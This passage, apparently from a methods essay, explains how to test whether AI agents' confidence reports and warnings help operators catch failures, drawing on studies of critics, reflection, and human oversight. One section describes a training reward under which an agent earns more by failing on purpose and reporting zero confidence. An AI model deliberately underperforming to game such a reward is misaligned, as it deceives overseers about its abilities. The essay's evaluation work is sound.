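| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC hardly changes in Oregon, but the lead time falls by two thirds, so a tester needs both figures. The lead times before clinicians acted may also be overstated, because the new alerts were live during the study. Some doctors may have ordered tests because of an alert, and those cases would count as ones the alert caught first.

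Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running the second version silently in 198,494 visits. Under the most common research definition of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they kept only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But under that definition, sepsis begins with the culture or the antibiotics, so this cutoff could hardly have removed any scores. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, another early sign of suspicion, the AUROC fell to 0.75. The result therefore depends on which action the tester treats as the first sign of suspicion.

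For an AI agent, that sign might be the operator opening the log, pausing the run or sending a correction. The tester should record when this happens with the warnings hidden from the operator, so that they can't prompt it, and should exclude warnings that come after it in both failed and successful runs. The invented agent gave 45 warnings in time to prevent a failure. If the operator had already opened the log before 20 of those warnings, only 25 of the 100 failures had a warning that came both in time and before the operator opened the log.

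## Runs with and without the reporting protocol

An agent usually won't rate its confidence at every step unless someone tells it to. Those instructions, together with any fixed response to the reports, make up a reporting protocol. For example, a protocol might tell the agent to state its confidence after each step and to make a new plan whenever the number falls below 70. Running the same tasks with and without the protocol tests whether it prevents failures, but even if fewer runs fail with it, the agent's reports may have contained no useful information.

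Under the protocol, the agent moving customer records into a new database stops at step 12, states a low confidence, writes that it isn't sure which column holds the phone numbers, makes a new plan, and then writes a correct script. Perhaps it only needed to write more before acting, and a request to summarize its progress would have helped just as much. The question about confidence may have led it to look for a mistake, which would be reactivity, a change in the model's state or work caused by asking for a self-report. The agent may also have acted on its own remark about the column. Or the new plan may have fixed the script regardless of the agent's confidence.

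The right change depends on which explanation is correct. If the extra writing helps, the operator can drop the reports and let the agent reason for longer. If new plans help no matter when the agent makes them, a timer can trigger them.

### Five arms

A tester can separate most of these effects with five arms, which are groups of runs that differ only in the instructions:

| Arm | What the agent writes | What follows |
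|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing extra | Nothing |
| B | An answer to an unrelated question, as long as a self-report | Nothing |
| C | A self-report | Nothing |
| D | A self-report | A fixed response to every warning |
| E | A self-report | The same response, equally often, at random |

If each letter stands for that arm's failure rate, the differences measure these effects:

| Difference | Effect |
|---|---|
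| B − A | Stopping to write more |
| C − B | Being asked about its own state, and having the report to read afterwards |
| E − C | The response at arbitrary moments |
| D − E | Timing the response by the warnings |

A plain comparison of runs with and without the protocol measures only D − A, the sum of the four differences. Only D − E depends on the warnings being informative.

Arm C still combines the effect of the question with the effect of the report's content. To separate them, the tester can delete each report right after recording it, or replace it with a report from another run of the same task. If the agent does as well with another run's report, the content of its own report probably wasn't what helped.

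Arm B is needed because the length of a prompt can produce a convincing false result. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed. The model reported the insertion more often when they asked about itself than when they asked about another AI model, at least for insertions in its early layers. They took this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. But the prompt about another model was longer. When they used equally long prompts about the model itself, it rarely reported the insertion in response to those either, and they withdrew that interpretation.

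The random responses in arm E need to match the warnings in task and timing as well as number. The invented agent gives most of its warnings on hard tasks, so if arm E spreads its responses evenly over all runs, arm D may do better just because its responses go to harder tasks. To test whether the agent recognizes failing runs, the tester can give each run in arm E the warning times from a different run of the same task. Both arms then respond equally often on each task and at the same steps.

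### Matching the runs

The runs in each comparison should use the same task, model version, starting state and budget. The budget can limit either total tokens or steps. Reports use tokens, so under a token limit an agent that writes them has fewer left for the task, and the comparison takes this into account. If the budget limits steps instead, reports don't count against it, and the agent that writes them gets extra computation. An operator who pays by the token will care more about the comparison under a token limit.

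The tester should also randomize the order of the arms and run them close together in time. A provider may update its model within days, or its servers may slow down and cause more runs to time out.

A tester can learn little about any single task from one run per arm, because the outcome can vary between identical runs. On the invented agent's hard tasks, half of all attempts fail, so two attempts with identical instructions will have different outcomes half the time. If only the run without the protocol fails, the difference may be due to chance rather than the protocol. With several runs per arm, the tester can compare failure rates on each task.

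Branching from a saved midpoint removes more of this noise. The tester saves the agent's conversation and working environment just before the first self-report, then continues several copies with the reporting protocol and several without it. The copies are identical up to that point, so any lasting difference between them comes from what happened afterwards. This works only if the tester can restore the environment, which rules out tasks where the agent has already sent emails to real customers. A single branch also measures the effect of one report, not the accumulated effect of reporting at every step.

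### An exact test for pairs

Suppose the tester runs 200 different tasks once with the protocol and once without it:

| | Fails with the protocol | Succeeds with the protocol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Succeeds without it | 8 | 144 | 152 |
| Total | 38 | 162 | 200 |

The failure rate falls from 24% to 19%. To find out whether this could be luck, McNemar's test uses only the 26 pairs with different outcomes. The other 174 pairs don't favor either arm. If the protocol made no difference, each of the 26 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8, in either direction:

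p = 2 × Σ (from k = 0 to 8) C(26, k) / 2²⁶ = 2 × 2,533,987 / 67,108,864 = 0.076

A protocol with no effect would therefore produce a result at least this uneven about 8% of the time. This is weak evidence that the protocol helps, short of the usual 5% standard. The 95% confidence interval runs from about half a percentage point more failures to 9 points fewer, so a large benefit is still possible. If the protocol cuts failures by five points with this pattern of pairs, the tester would need somewhat more than 400 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

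Pairing helps, because comparing 48 failures in 200 runs with 38 in another 200 as if the runs were unpaired would give a p-value of 0.22. The choice of formula also matters, because a common approximation to McNemar's test gives 0.0499 for the paired data. A tester who saw both the exact and approximate results could report whichever they preferred, so the analysis plan should specify the version in advance.

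The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they wouldn't be if they came from 50 tasks with four pairs each. In that case, the tester can calculate the difference in failure rates for each task and compare the average difference with the averages that result from randomly swapping the labels "with" and "without" for whole tasks.

Even a p-value of 0.001 would only show that the whole protocol reduced failures. Attributing the reduction to the warnings requires the other arms.

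### Whether asking for confidence changes the work

Studies give good reason to suspect reactivity in people. Martorell and Bianchi cite studies in which asking people about a behavior changed how often they did it, and asking them to report an emotion changed their physical response. They also cite Double and Birney, who found that asking people to judge their own performance can change it.

The newest direct test on language models, in *Darmok* (2026), found that asking a model to score and justify its confidence had almost no effect. The paper describes a system for solving cryptic crosswords. Its experiment gave 463 clues to two models in three arms, for 2,778 calls in total. One arm used the full prompt, one used nearly the same prompt without the request for confidence, and one asked only for the answer.

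Removing the request for confidence barely changed accuracy. Gemini gave exactly the same answer with and without the request on 317 of 322 clues (98.4%), so its accuracy on those clues can't have changed by more than 1.6 percentage points. When the researchers repeated an identical prompt, the answers matched on 347 of 359 clues (96.7%), so the request changed Gemini's answers no more than chance did.

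The comparison covers only the 322 clues that Gemini completed in both arms, so it would miss an effect on whether the model finishes. Each clue also takes one short answer, while an agent that reports at every step keeps its reports in context, and a slight influence at each step could build up over a long run. The result makes a large effect on single answers less likely, but testing agents still requires arms A and C.

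If the operator needs the report only after the work is done, asking for it in a separate call avoids the problem, because a question asked afterwards can't affect an answer that already exists. Meyer and colleagues used a separate call in part of their trivia test. An operator can also put the question to a copy of a running agent and let the original continue without it, although the copy's tokens still cost money.

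Rewarding a report for accuracy is riskier than asking for one without a reward. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025), a study of how economists measure beliefs, concludes that such rewards typically distort people's behavior in the task itself. It suggests that most of the confidence questions researchers have used can't avoid this, though questions based directly on expected payoffs could.

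The same incentive can arise when a developer trains an agent. Suppose the agent earns half a point for success, plus one minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an agent that tries and states a confidence of 30% earns 0.94 on average (0.15 for success and 0.79 for confidence). An agent that fails on purpose and states a confidence of 0% earns 1. Hathidara used such a confidence reward without making the agent worse at its chores, so the problem isn't inevitable. But a tester should compare an agent trained with the reward to one trained without it, because switching off the reports after training won't undo what the agent learned.

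### BODHI

Some protocols are meant to change the model's work. Arslan et al. (2026) tested one such protocol, BODHI (balanced, open-minded, diagnostic, humble and inquisitive), in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*. BODHI makes a medical model examine its uncertainty before it replies.

The method calls the model twice. According to the software's PyPI page, *BODHI*, the model first writes down its assessment, what it is unsure about, what it needs to know, any red flags, and the advice it considers safe. It then receives the original message again with this analysis, and writes a reply that asks for the missing information and expresses its doubts. The tone of the reply depends on both confidence and clinical complexity. According to Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, the model should proceed and monitor when confidence is high in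 a routine case, and hand over to a human expert when it is uncertain in a high-stakes case.

Arslan et al. used 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, and repeated the test with five random seeds. The table combines their figures with the overall scores in The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI*:

| Model | Score without BODHI | Score with BODHI | Replies with a clarifying question, without | With |
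|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.5% | 19.1% | 7.8% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 73.5% |

BODHI clearly changed how the models replied, but it is less clear that recognizing their own uncertainty made the replies better. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that GPT-4.1 grades each reply against criteria written by physicians, and that seeking context is one of the benchmark's themes. BODHI instructs a model to seek context, so some of the gain may come from following that instruction. That probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because GPT-4o-mini began asking questions in most of its replies and gained only 2.2 points.

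A model that asks a question in 97.3% of cases comes close to the "always warn" rule. If nearly all of these difficult cases lack important information, asking is the right behavior, but they can't be used to test whether the model would refrain from asking when it already had what it needed. A fair test would also include cases with no missing information. The protocol also lowered communication scores by roughly 12 points for both models, according to The Brighter Side of News. The researchers argue that the benchmark may be penalizing appropriate caution.

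Arslan et al. report a Cohen's d of 11.56 for the 16.6-point gain. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which implies a standard deviation of only 1.4 points here. Scores on individual cases must vary far more than that, so the calculation probably used the averages of the five repetitions. If so, the large d means that the gain is repeatable on the same 200 cases, but it gives little information about how much the gain would vary from case to case.

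The comparison corresponds to arms A and D. Having the model first write an equally long summary of the case, without mentioning uncertainty, would show how much of the gain comes from extra writing. A single instruction to ask about missing information would show whether the self-assessment is necessary. Giving the model the analysis from a different run of the same case would test whether its own analysis matters.

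### Feeding stated uncertainty back to an agent

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) includes more of the arms in a study of agents. Its method, AUQ, has two parts. At every step, the agent states a confidence from 0 to 1 and explains its doubts, and both stay in its memory. If the confidence is below a threshold, the agent reflects before acting. Li and colleagues later compared AUQ with restarting finished runs.

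During reflection, the agent produces three new proposals that address the doubts it described. Each possible action gets a score:

Score of an action = sum of the confidence in proposals for that action / 3

Suppose one proposal is to search the shelf, with a confidence of 0.9, and two are to open the fridge, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.7. The shelf scores 0.30 and the fridge 0.43, so the agent opens the fridge. If the best score is below the threshold, the agent loads its full history and reflects again.

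Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately on ALFWorld's household chores and on WebShop, a simulated online store. They also tested two other ways of using extra computation:

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reports kept in memory, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |
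| Unguided checking of its own actions | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Several samples combined by vote | 69.5% | 37.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from the response. Keeping the reports in memory, which is close to arm C, gained only 2.1 points on each set of tasks. Nearly all the ALFWorld success rates are whole numbers of tasks out of 140, so 2.1 points is a difference of three tasks. Even if keeping the reports turned three failures into successes and no successes into failures, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25.

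The full method changed more outcomes. Zhang and colleagues write that it corrected 14.3% of the ordinary agent's failures and lost 3.6% of its successes, but those shares would raise the success rate by only about three points, not the 10.7 in the table. If the percentages are instead shares of all 140 tasks, the method corrected 20 failures and lost 5 successes, which matches the 10.7 points. On that reading, the exact p-value is 0.004, so the gain is unlikely to be due to luck.

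Extra computation alone explains some of the gain, since voting over several samples raised ALFWorld success by 5.9 points. Reflection guided by low confidence beat both alternatives, which suggests that the reports helped. But the reflection also gave the agent a list of specific doubts, three new proposals and sometimes a longer history. An arm that triggered the same reflection at random, at the same rate, would show whether the confidence threshold contributed anything. The ordinary agent may not be a clean arm A either, because Zhang and colleagues report how well its confidence predicted success, so they must have obtained a confidence reading from it.

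Reflection can also make later reports less reliable. The agent's confidence usually rose after it reflected, and it often rose more in runs that went on to fail. Zhang and colleagues call this delusional confirmation. A rise in confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 after a new plan does not necessarily mean that the plan has fixed the problem.

### Runs rescued and runs disrupted

Whether a response helps depends on how many failures it prevents and how many successes it spoils. Vasudev and colleagues call these recoveries and disruptions. If a share p of runs fail without intervention, a share r of those failures recover with it, and a share d of the successes fail with it, then

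Change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The change is positive when

p > d / (r + d)

In their study, a small separate model served as the critic and intervened when it put the risk of failure above 60%, up to three times per run. The most informative results come from HotPotQA, the set of questions that require facts from several documents. Vasudev and colleagues also calculated the success rate if the critic had intervened only in runs that fail without it. That figure counts the rescues alone, so the disruptions follow by subtraction. Per 100 questions, after recalibrating the critic and having it undo the agent's last action:

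| Agent | Successes without critic | Rescued | Disrupted | Successes with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 54.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 68.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 4.0 | 29.5 | 38.5 |

For MiniMax, r is 11% and d is 46%, so the intervention would help only if more than 81% of runs were going to fail, and the actual failure rate was 36%. The study's appendix also reports totals of 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax, but these would leave its success rate almost unchanged, which contradicts the drop of about 26 points. Elsewhere, the appendix gives a ratio of 7.3 disruptions per recovery, which fits the table.

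The disruptions all occurred in runs where the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. Asked for the Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man", Qwen immediately and correctly answered "Gweilo". After three interventions, it gave Chinese characters instead of the English term and failed. Interventions also fixed some hasty answers. Qwen first guessed that Nick Carter had released more solo albums than Brady Seals, but after three interventions it did more research and corrected itself. MiniMax often kept undoing and retrying until it ran out of steps. The share of its runs that ended without any answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

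Some of the rescues and disruptions may be ordinary variation between attempts. If Qwen made two complete attempts at each question and a perfect judge picked the better one, its success rate would be 68%. Assuming both attempts ran without the critic, the second would succeed on about 11 questions in 100 where the first failed, and fail on about 11 where the first succeeded. The critic's 7.7 rescues and 10.0 disruptions are no higher than that. GLM's figures are also within the range expected from repetition, but MiniMax's 29.5 disruptions are far outside it. This variation inflates both r and d but cancels out on average in the net change, so the net change is the safer figure to report.

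Vasudev and colleagues compared the critic with random interventions for Qwen. Success was 57% without interventions, 51% with the critic and 49% with interventions at random steps at the same rate. So an accurate critic was hardly better than chance at choosing when to intervene. The two-point difference between the critic and random interventions is too small to interpret, because the same critic setting gave 54.7% in the main experiment. They also tried adding a warning to the agent's context instead of undoing its action. Success was 49.7% with the warning visible and 52.0% with its text removed. Without the text, almost nothing should have affected the agent, yet success was still five points below the baseline. That is about the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect, so it may be due to chance.

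ALFWorld gave more favorable results because the agents usually failed there. In a pilot on 50 tasks, Qwen failed about 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d was about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula predicted a gain of 4.7 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best of four versions of the intervention raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6% (one-sided p = 0.014). If that p-value doesn't already account for picking the best of four, a correction would raise it to 0.056. The other two agents gained at most 1.1 points.

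The advice to avoid early interventions doesn't hold for both tasks. On HotPotQA, allowing interventions only after step 5 gave 53%, compared with 51% for the critic. On ALFWorld, undoing actions only late in the run lowered Qwen's success rate from 5.8% without any intervention to 4.3%.

When warnings trigger the response, the formula is easier to apply to the warned runs alone. The failure rate p is then the positive predictive value. The invented agent's response rescues 20 of the 60 warned runs that would fail and disrupts 30 of the 90 that would succeed, so r and d are both one third. This puts the threshold at 50%, above the 40% of warnings that are correct. With the same warnings, a gentler response that disrupted 15 successes instead of 30 would lower the threshold to 33% and produce a net gain of five runs.

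Here is what the tester would find on average in 1,000 runs per arm, if each intervention rescues or disrupts a run with the same probability of one third:

| When the operator's software intervenes | Would fail | Would succeed | Rescued | Disrupted | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| At the agent's warnings | 60 | 90 | 20 | 30 | 890 |
| In a random 15% of all runs | 15 | 135 | 5 | 45 | 860 |
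| At random, equally often on each task | 60 | 90 | 20 | 30 | 890 |

Responding to warnings produces 30 more successes than responding in randomly chosen runs, but the last row shows that this advantage comes entirely from responding more often on hard tasks.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching on any intervention. A pilot that size may reveal damage as severe as MiniMax's, but it is too small for an agent that rarely fails. Fifty runs of the invented agent would include about five failures, and the response would rescue one. The tester can learn more by saving 50 runs at the moment a warning appears, then continuing each several times with the response and several times without it. About 20 of those runs would fail without intervention and 30 would succeed, so rescues and disruptions would be common enough to measure.

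## Whether the warning changed the operator's decision

A warning to a human operator has an effect only if the operator notices it, takes it seriously and does something they would not otherwise have done. To measure that effect, the tester has to estimate what the same operator would have done with the same run without the warning.

Suppose operators see a warning in 75 of the invented agent's runs and intervene in 45 of them. This 60% intervention rate can overstate the warning's effect, because warnings often appear alongside other signs of trouble that operators can see, such as error messages. If operators would have intervened in 30 of the 75 runs without the warning, it added only 15 interventions.

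Asking operators whether the warning helped doesn't settle whether it changed their decision. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic problems and an AI model's answers to them. People who also saw a summary of the model's reasoning trusted the system more and enjoyed using it more than people who saw only the answers, but they didn't solve more problems.

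Counting what operators do after a warning doesn't help much either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw an AI agent's work on code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, which would have looked like careful oversight in an activity log, but often not in a way that could have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

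### Deciding before and after the warning

One way to estimate what an operator would have done without the warning is to have the operator read the log and decide whether to step in, then see the warning and decide again.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 283 people recruited online. Each person read the records of 15 university students and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI system's suggestion and answered again. Their first answers were right 65.5% of the time and their final answers 72.3%. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%), so people with its help did about as well as if they had copied it.

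When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell good suggestions from bad ones only to some extent. Taking a second look probably had little effect by itself, since people almost never abandoned an answer that the AI agreed with.

This design needs fairly few participants because each person serves as their own comparison. But the first question makes operators study a run they might never have opened, so it can exaggerate how much they would have noticed without help. It can also make them reluctant to change their answer. In the student task, people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to switch. The first decision also shows only what the operator would do at that moment. In a live run, they might have spotted the problem three steps later, so the warning would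 only have made them act sooner.

### Hiding some of the warnings

The tester can avoid asking for a first decision by hiding some of the warnings. Software records each warning the agent produces, then randomly decides whether to display it. Runs whose warnings aren't displayed form the hidden-warning arm. Because chance determines which runs go in each group, the two groups should contain similar tasks and error messages. The tester can therefore use what operators do in the hidden-warning arm to estimate what they would have done in the other runs without the warning.

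Here is a possible result for the invented agent's 150 warned runs:

| | Operator intervened | Operator did not intervene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shown | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Warning hidden | 30 | 45 | 75 |

The operators intervened in 60% of the runs with a visible warning and 40% of the runs with a hidden one, so the warning raised the intervention rate by 20 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

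√(0.6 × 0.4 / 75 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 75) = 0.08

The 95% confidence interval is 20 ± 1.96 × 8 points, or about 4 to 36. The warning very probably changed some decisions, but the effect could be small or large.

The tester should count interventions from the same moment in both arms, when the software decides whether to show the warning. Every run should also stay in the arm the software chose for it, even if the operator was away from the desk when the warning appeared. If the tester dropped 25 such runs from the visible-warning arm, the two arms would no longer be comparable, because nobody can pick out the matching runs in the hidden-warning arm.

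It also helps to record when the operator took each step, not just whether they acted. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, as they handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In one scenario, the researchers recorded when each person took manual control of a valve and finished adjusting it, and when the alarm cleared. The equivalents for an AI agent would be when the operator pauses the run, when they finish correcting it, and when the agent is back on course. A warning might make operators pause sooner without helping them find the right correction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly treats monitoring and intervention as separate processes, each with its own requirements.

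### How much people notice unaided

An experiment with simulated drones gives an idea of how many problems people catch without a warning. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people recruited online watch 24 changing numbers for four drones and click on any that reached a critical value. Participants read a briefing before each scene that covered some of the coming problems, and a voice assistant gave alerts during the scene.

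One version of the assistant described all problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time and could only beep. The other version kept its alerts short when it judged that the listener could work out the rest. For example, if the listener expected a particular drone's battery to fail, it said only that a battery was low. It used the time it saved to announce other problems.

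The first version gave no alerts for problems that arose late in a scene, but people still caught 47% of them. The second version gave alerts for 83% of the late problems, and people caught 90%. Crediting the alerts with the full 90% would overstate their effect by a factor of about two.

The two assistants also differed in what they had said earlier in the scene, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding a warning or of changing its wording. People caught 85.8% of all problems with the second, shorter version and 78.5% with the first, without clicking noticeably more indiscriminately. About half of the extra catches were late problems. The shorter wording probably helped mainly by leaving time for alerts that the other assistant never gave. People found a problem that fit the alert 95% of the time with short alerts and 98% with full descriptions, so the short alerts did not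 confuse them much.

### When one warning affects the next run

Hiding warnings run by run works best if a warning affects only the run it appears in, but often it will affect others too. An operator who sees a warning about a missing file may check for missing files in the next ten runs, including runs whose warnings are hidden. The runs with hidden warnings then become more like the runs with visible ones, so the measured effect is too small.

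The tester can instead assign whole operators at random, so that some work with the warnings and others without them. The price is a less precise result, because decisions by the same operator tend to resemble each other. If each operator handles m warned runs, and a share ρ of the variation in decisions comes from differences between operators, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

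Suppose ten operators each handle 15 of the 150 warned runs, and ρ is 0.1. The factor is 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4, so the 150 runs carry about as much information as 63 independent ones. The same difference of 20 points would then have an interval from about −4 to 44, so it could easily be due to chance. With so few operators, even that interval is too narrow.

Randomly assigning warnings by period recovers some of the lost precision. Each operator works with warnings in some weeks and without them in others, in random order, so the tester can compare each operator's decisions with and without them. Habits from one week may carry over into the next, so the tester should discard data from the first few days after each change, though it is hard to know in advance how many. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a visible failure could prompt people to examine the agent's work more closely, but the effect did not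 always last.

### Acting on alarms and relaxing without them

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish between compliance (acting when an alarm goes off) and reliance (relaxing when it is silent). False alarms tend to make operators comply less, and finding out about missed failures gives them a reason to rely on the system less.

The invented agent could cause trouble in both ways. Since 60% of its warnings are false, operators may stop responding to them. Runs without a warning succeed 95% of the time, so operators may also stop checking those, even though they include 40 of the 100 failures. Suppose operators with no warning system would have caught 10 of those 40 by looking through the logs. If they stop looking once they have the system, its warnings must prevent more than 10 other failures to reduce the total.

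Operators who have learned to relax when they see no warning may miss failures they would otherwise have caught. A test that hides some warnings from operators can't detect this loss, because it includes only runs in which a warning fired. It can even make the warnings look more useful than they are, because these operators also relax when a warning is hidden, and so intervene less than they would with no warning system. To measure reliance, the tester has to switch the whole system off for some operators or periods and compare failures across all runs.

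Telling operators that some warnings are hidden reduces the danger but creates a different bias. Operators will probably watch runs that show no warning more closely than they would in normal use, so the warnings will seem less useful.

Reassurance can influence people more than a sign of trouble does. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants could also see what the system had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, showing them made people follow the advice more often, although the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, showing them made no difference to people's decisions. Green labels on an operator's display may likewise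 reduce checking more than red labels increase it.

### Fatigue without false alarms

People can also tire of messages that are always right. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people recruited online make eight personal finance decisions. Each time, they chose an option, received advice from an AI system and could then switch. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the session and displayed a message that none was available. The other group received advice every time. The study then compared how often the two groups switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both received advice.

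| Participants | Switched after constant advice | Switched after advice with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The gaps affected experts and non-experts differently (p = 0.016), though the small drop among non-experts could be due to chance. The "experts" were the people who rated their own financial skills most highly, not professionals.

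A further analysis covered self-rated experts whose first choice was wrong. Before the first gap, acceptance of the advice was 61% in the group with gaps and 57% in the group with constant advice. Afterwards, it was 67% with gaps but only 41% with constant advice. The gaps therefore seem to have prevented a decline rather than made the advice more persuasive. This comparison covers only 182 decisions, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

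The researchers suggest that evaluating advice every time is tiring. Self-rated experts did report less mental burden when the AI sometimes gave no advice, by half a point on a five-point scale. But by the researchers' estimate, this explains only 2.3 of the 15.1 percentage points by which acceptance increased. Also, where the other group got no advice, people with constant advice twice received a recommendation to switch to an alternative that was good but not necessarily better than their own choice. These needless suggestions may have annoyed them, although the researchers found no sign that the number of disagreements caused the decline.

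Wolczynski and colleagues cite similar evidence from a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues, in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped considering AI tools' findings because evaluating them took too much effort.

These results complicate a trial with hidden warnings, because hiding half of the warnings halves the number operators have to read, which may make them more responsive to the rest than they would be in normal use. A tester who suspects this can hide 10% of warnings instead of 50%, though this widens the confidence interval, or can show all warnings to some operators and none to others.

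### Changed decisions and better ones

A warning can change an operator's decision without improving it. An intervention is warranted only if the run would otherwise have failed. To check this, the tester can save a copy of each run when the warning fires and let the copy finish without an operator. A copy may not end exactly as the original would have, but over many runs the errors should roughly cancel out.

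Random assignment gives each arm about 30 of the 60 warned runs that would fail and about 45 of the 90 that would succeed. The next table shows two ways the visible warnings could have raised the number of interventions from 30 to 45. As in the earlier example, each intervention has a one-in-three chance of changing the run's outcome, either rescuing a run that would fail or spoiling one that would succeed.

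| | Warning hidden | Shown, operators simply obey it more often | Shown, operators investigate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted interventions (of 30) | 15 | 21 | 27 |
| Unwarranted interventions (of 45) | 15 | 24 | 18 |
| Total interventions | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Failures rescued | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Successes spoiled | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Successful runs (of 75) | 45 | 44 | 48 |

The warning raises the intervention rate by 20 points whether it leads operators to obey it more often or to read the log and intervene only if they find something wrong. When they obey it more often, 40% of the added interventions are warranted, because 40% of warned runs would fail, and there is one fewer success than without the warning. When they read the log first, 80% of the added interventions are warranted, and there are three more successes.

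Showing that warnings improve outcomes takes far more data than showing that they change decisions. The tester needs about 94 warned runs in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the intervention rate from 40% to 60%. For the same chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 64%, the tester needs about 2,300 warned runs in each arm. Because the agent gives a warning in only 15% of runs, that requires about 31,000 runs in total. Counting warranted and unwarranted interventions is an intermediate step that needs less data than comparing success rates.

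Experiments on AI advice use similar counts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 of them and point out that neither trust ratings nor the number of times people switch can show whether they were right to follow the AI. Nearly half of the experiments use a pair of measures that can:

Relative AI reliance = share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right

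Relative self-reliance = share of right first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong

In the student task, these were 48% and 66%, which add up to 114%. If someone switched at random, the two figures would add up to 100% on average, so the participants distinguished right from wrong advice only slightly better than chance (Youden's J = 0.14).

Some ways of presenting advice raise the first measure only by lowering the second. Spillner and colleagues gave some participants a written explanation of the AI's suggestion. Within this group, people with no previous experience of AI switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. The explanation was persuasive but hardly helped them judge the suggestion.

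### What reliability information does

A readout's effect on decisions may depend on what information it gives the operator. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of reliability information with 272 people recruited online. Participants used census data to judge whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI's suggestions were right in 32 of the 40 cases, and participants learned after each decision whether their answer was correct.

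| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI suggestion | 78.0% |
| The suggestion alone | 79.0% |
| The suggestion, after learning that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The suggestion and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The suggestion and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

A general statement of accuracy made almost no difference, unsurprisingly, because it is the same for every case. Information about the particular case worked somewhat better. But the group without AI took part separately, so it was not randomly assigned. Among the four randomly assigned groups, showing confidence gained 3.5 points over showing the suggestion alone, which is only just statistically significant by a rough calculation. The 2.5-point gain from showing accuracy on similar people could well be due to chance.

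Behzad and colleagues chose the eight cases where the AI was wrong so that its confidence was low in four and high in four. Compared with people who saw only the AI's suggestion, those who also saw its confidence followed the wrong suggestion less often when confidence was low and more often when it was high. Showing the AI's accuracy on similar people had the same two effects. Operators who see a confidence readout may likewise catch more of the failures it flags and fewer of those it doesn't.

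In this study, people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases followed its confident errors slightly less often than people who saw its confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both groups followed these errors more often than people who saw neither. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article that applies the study to doctors, describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong, which these results hardly support.

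A warning might help more if it also showed the operator where to look. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary confidence cues with a tool that marks doubtful passages in a long AI answer, explains the doubt and suggests what to do about it. When participants could do only limited checking, the 18 of them checked answers more efficiently with the tool. Their task resembles that of an operator who investigates before intervening, but the study was small and they were checking text rather than supervising an agent.

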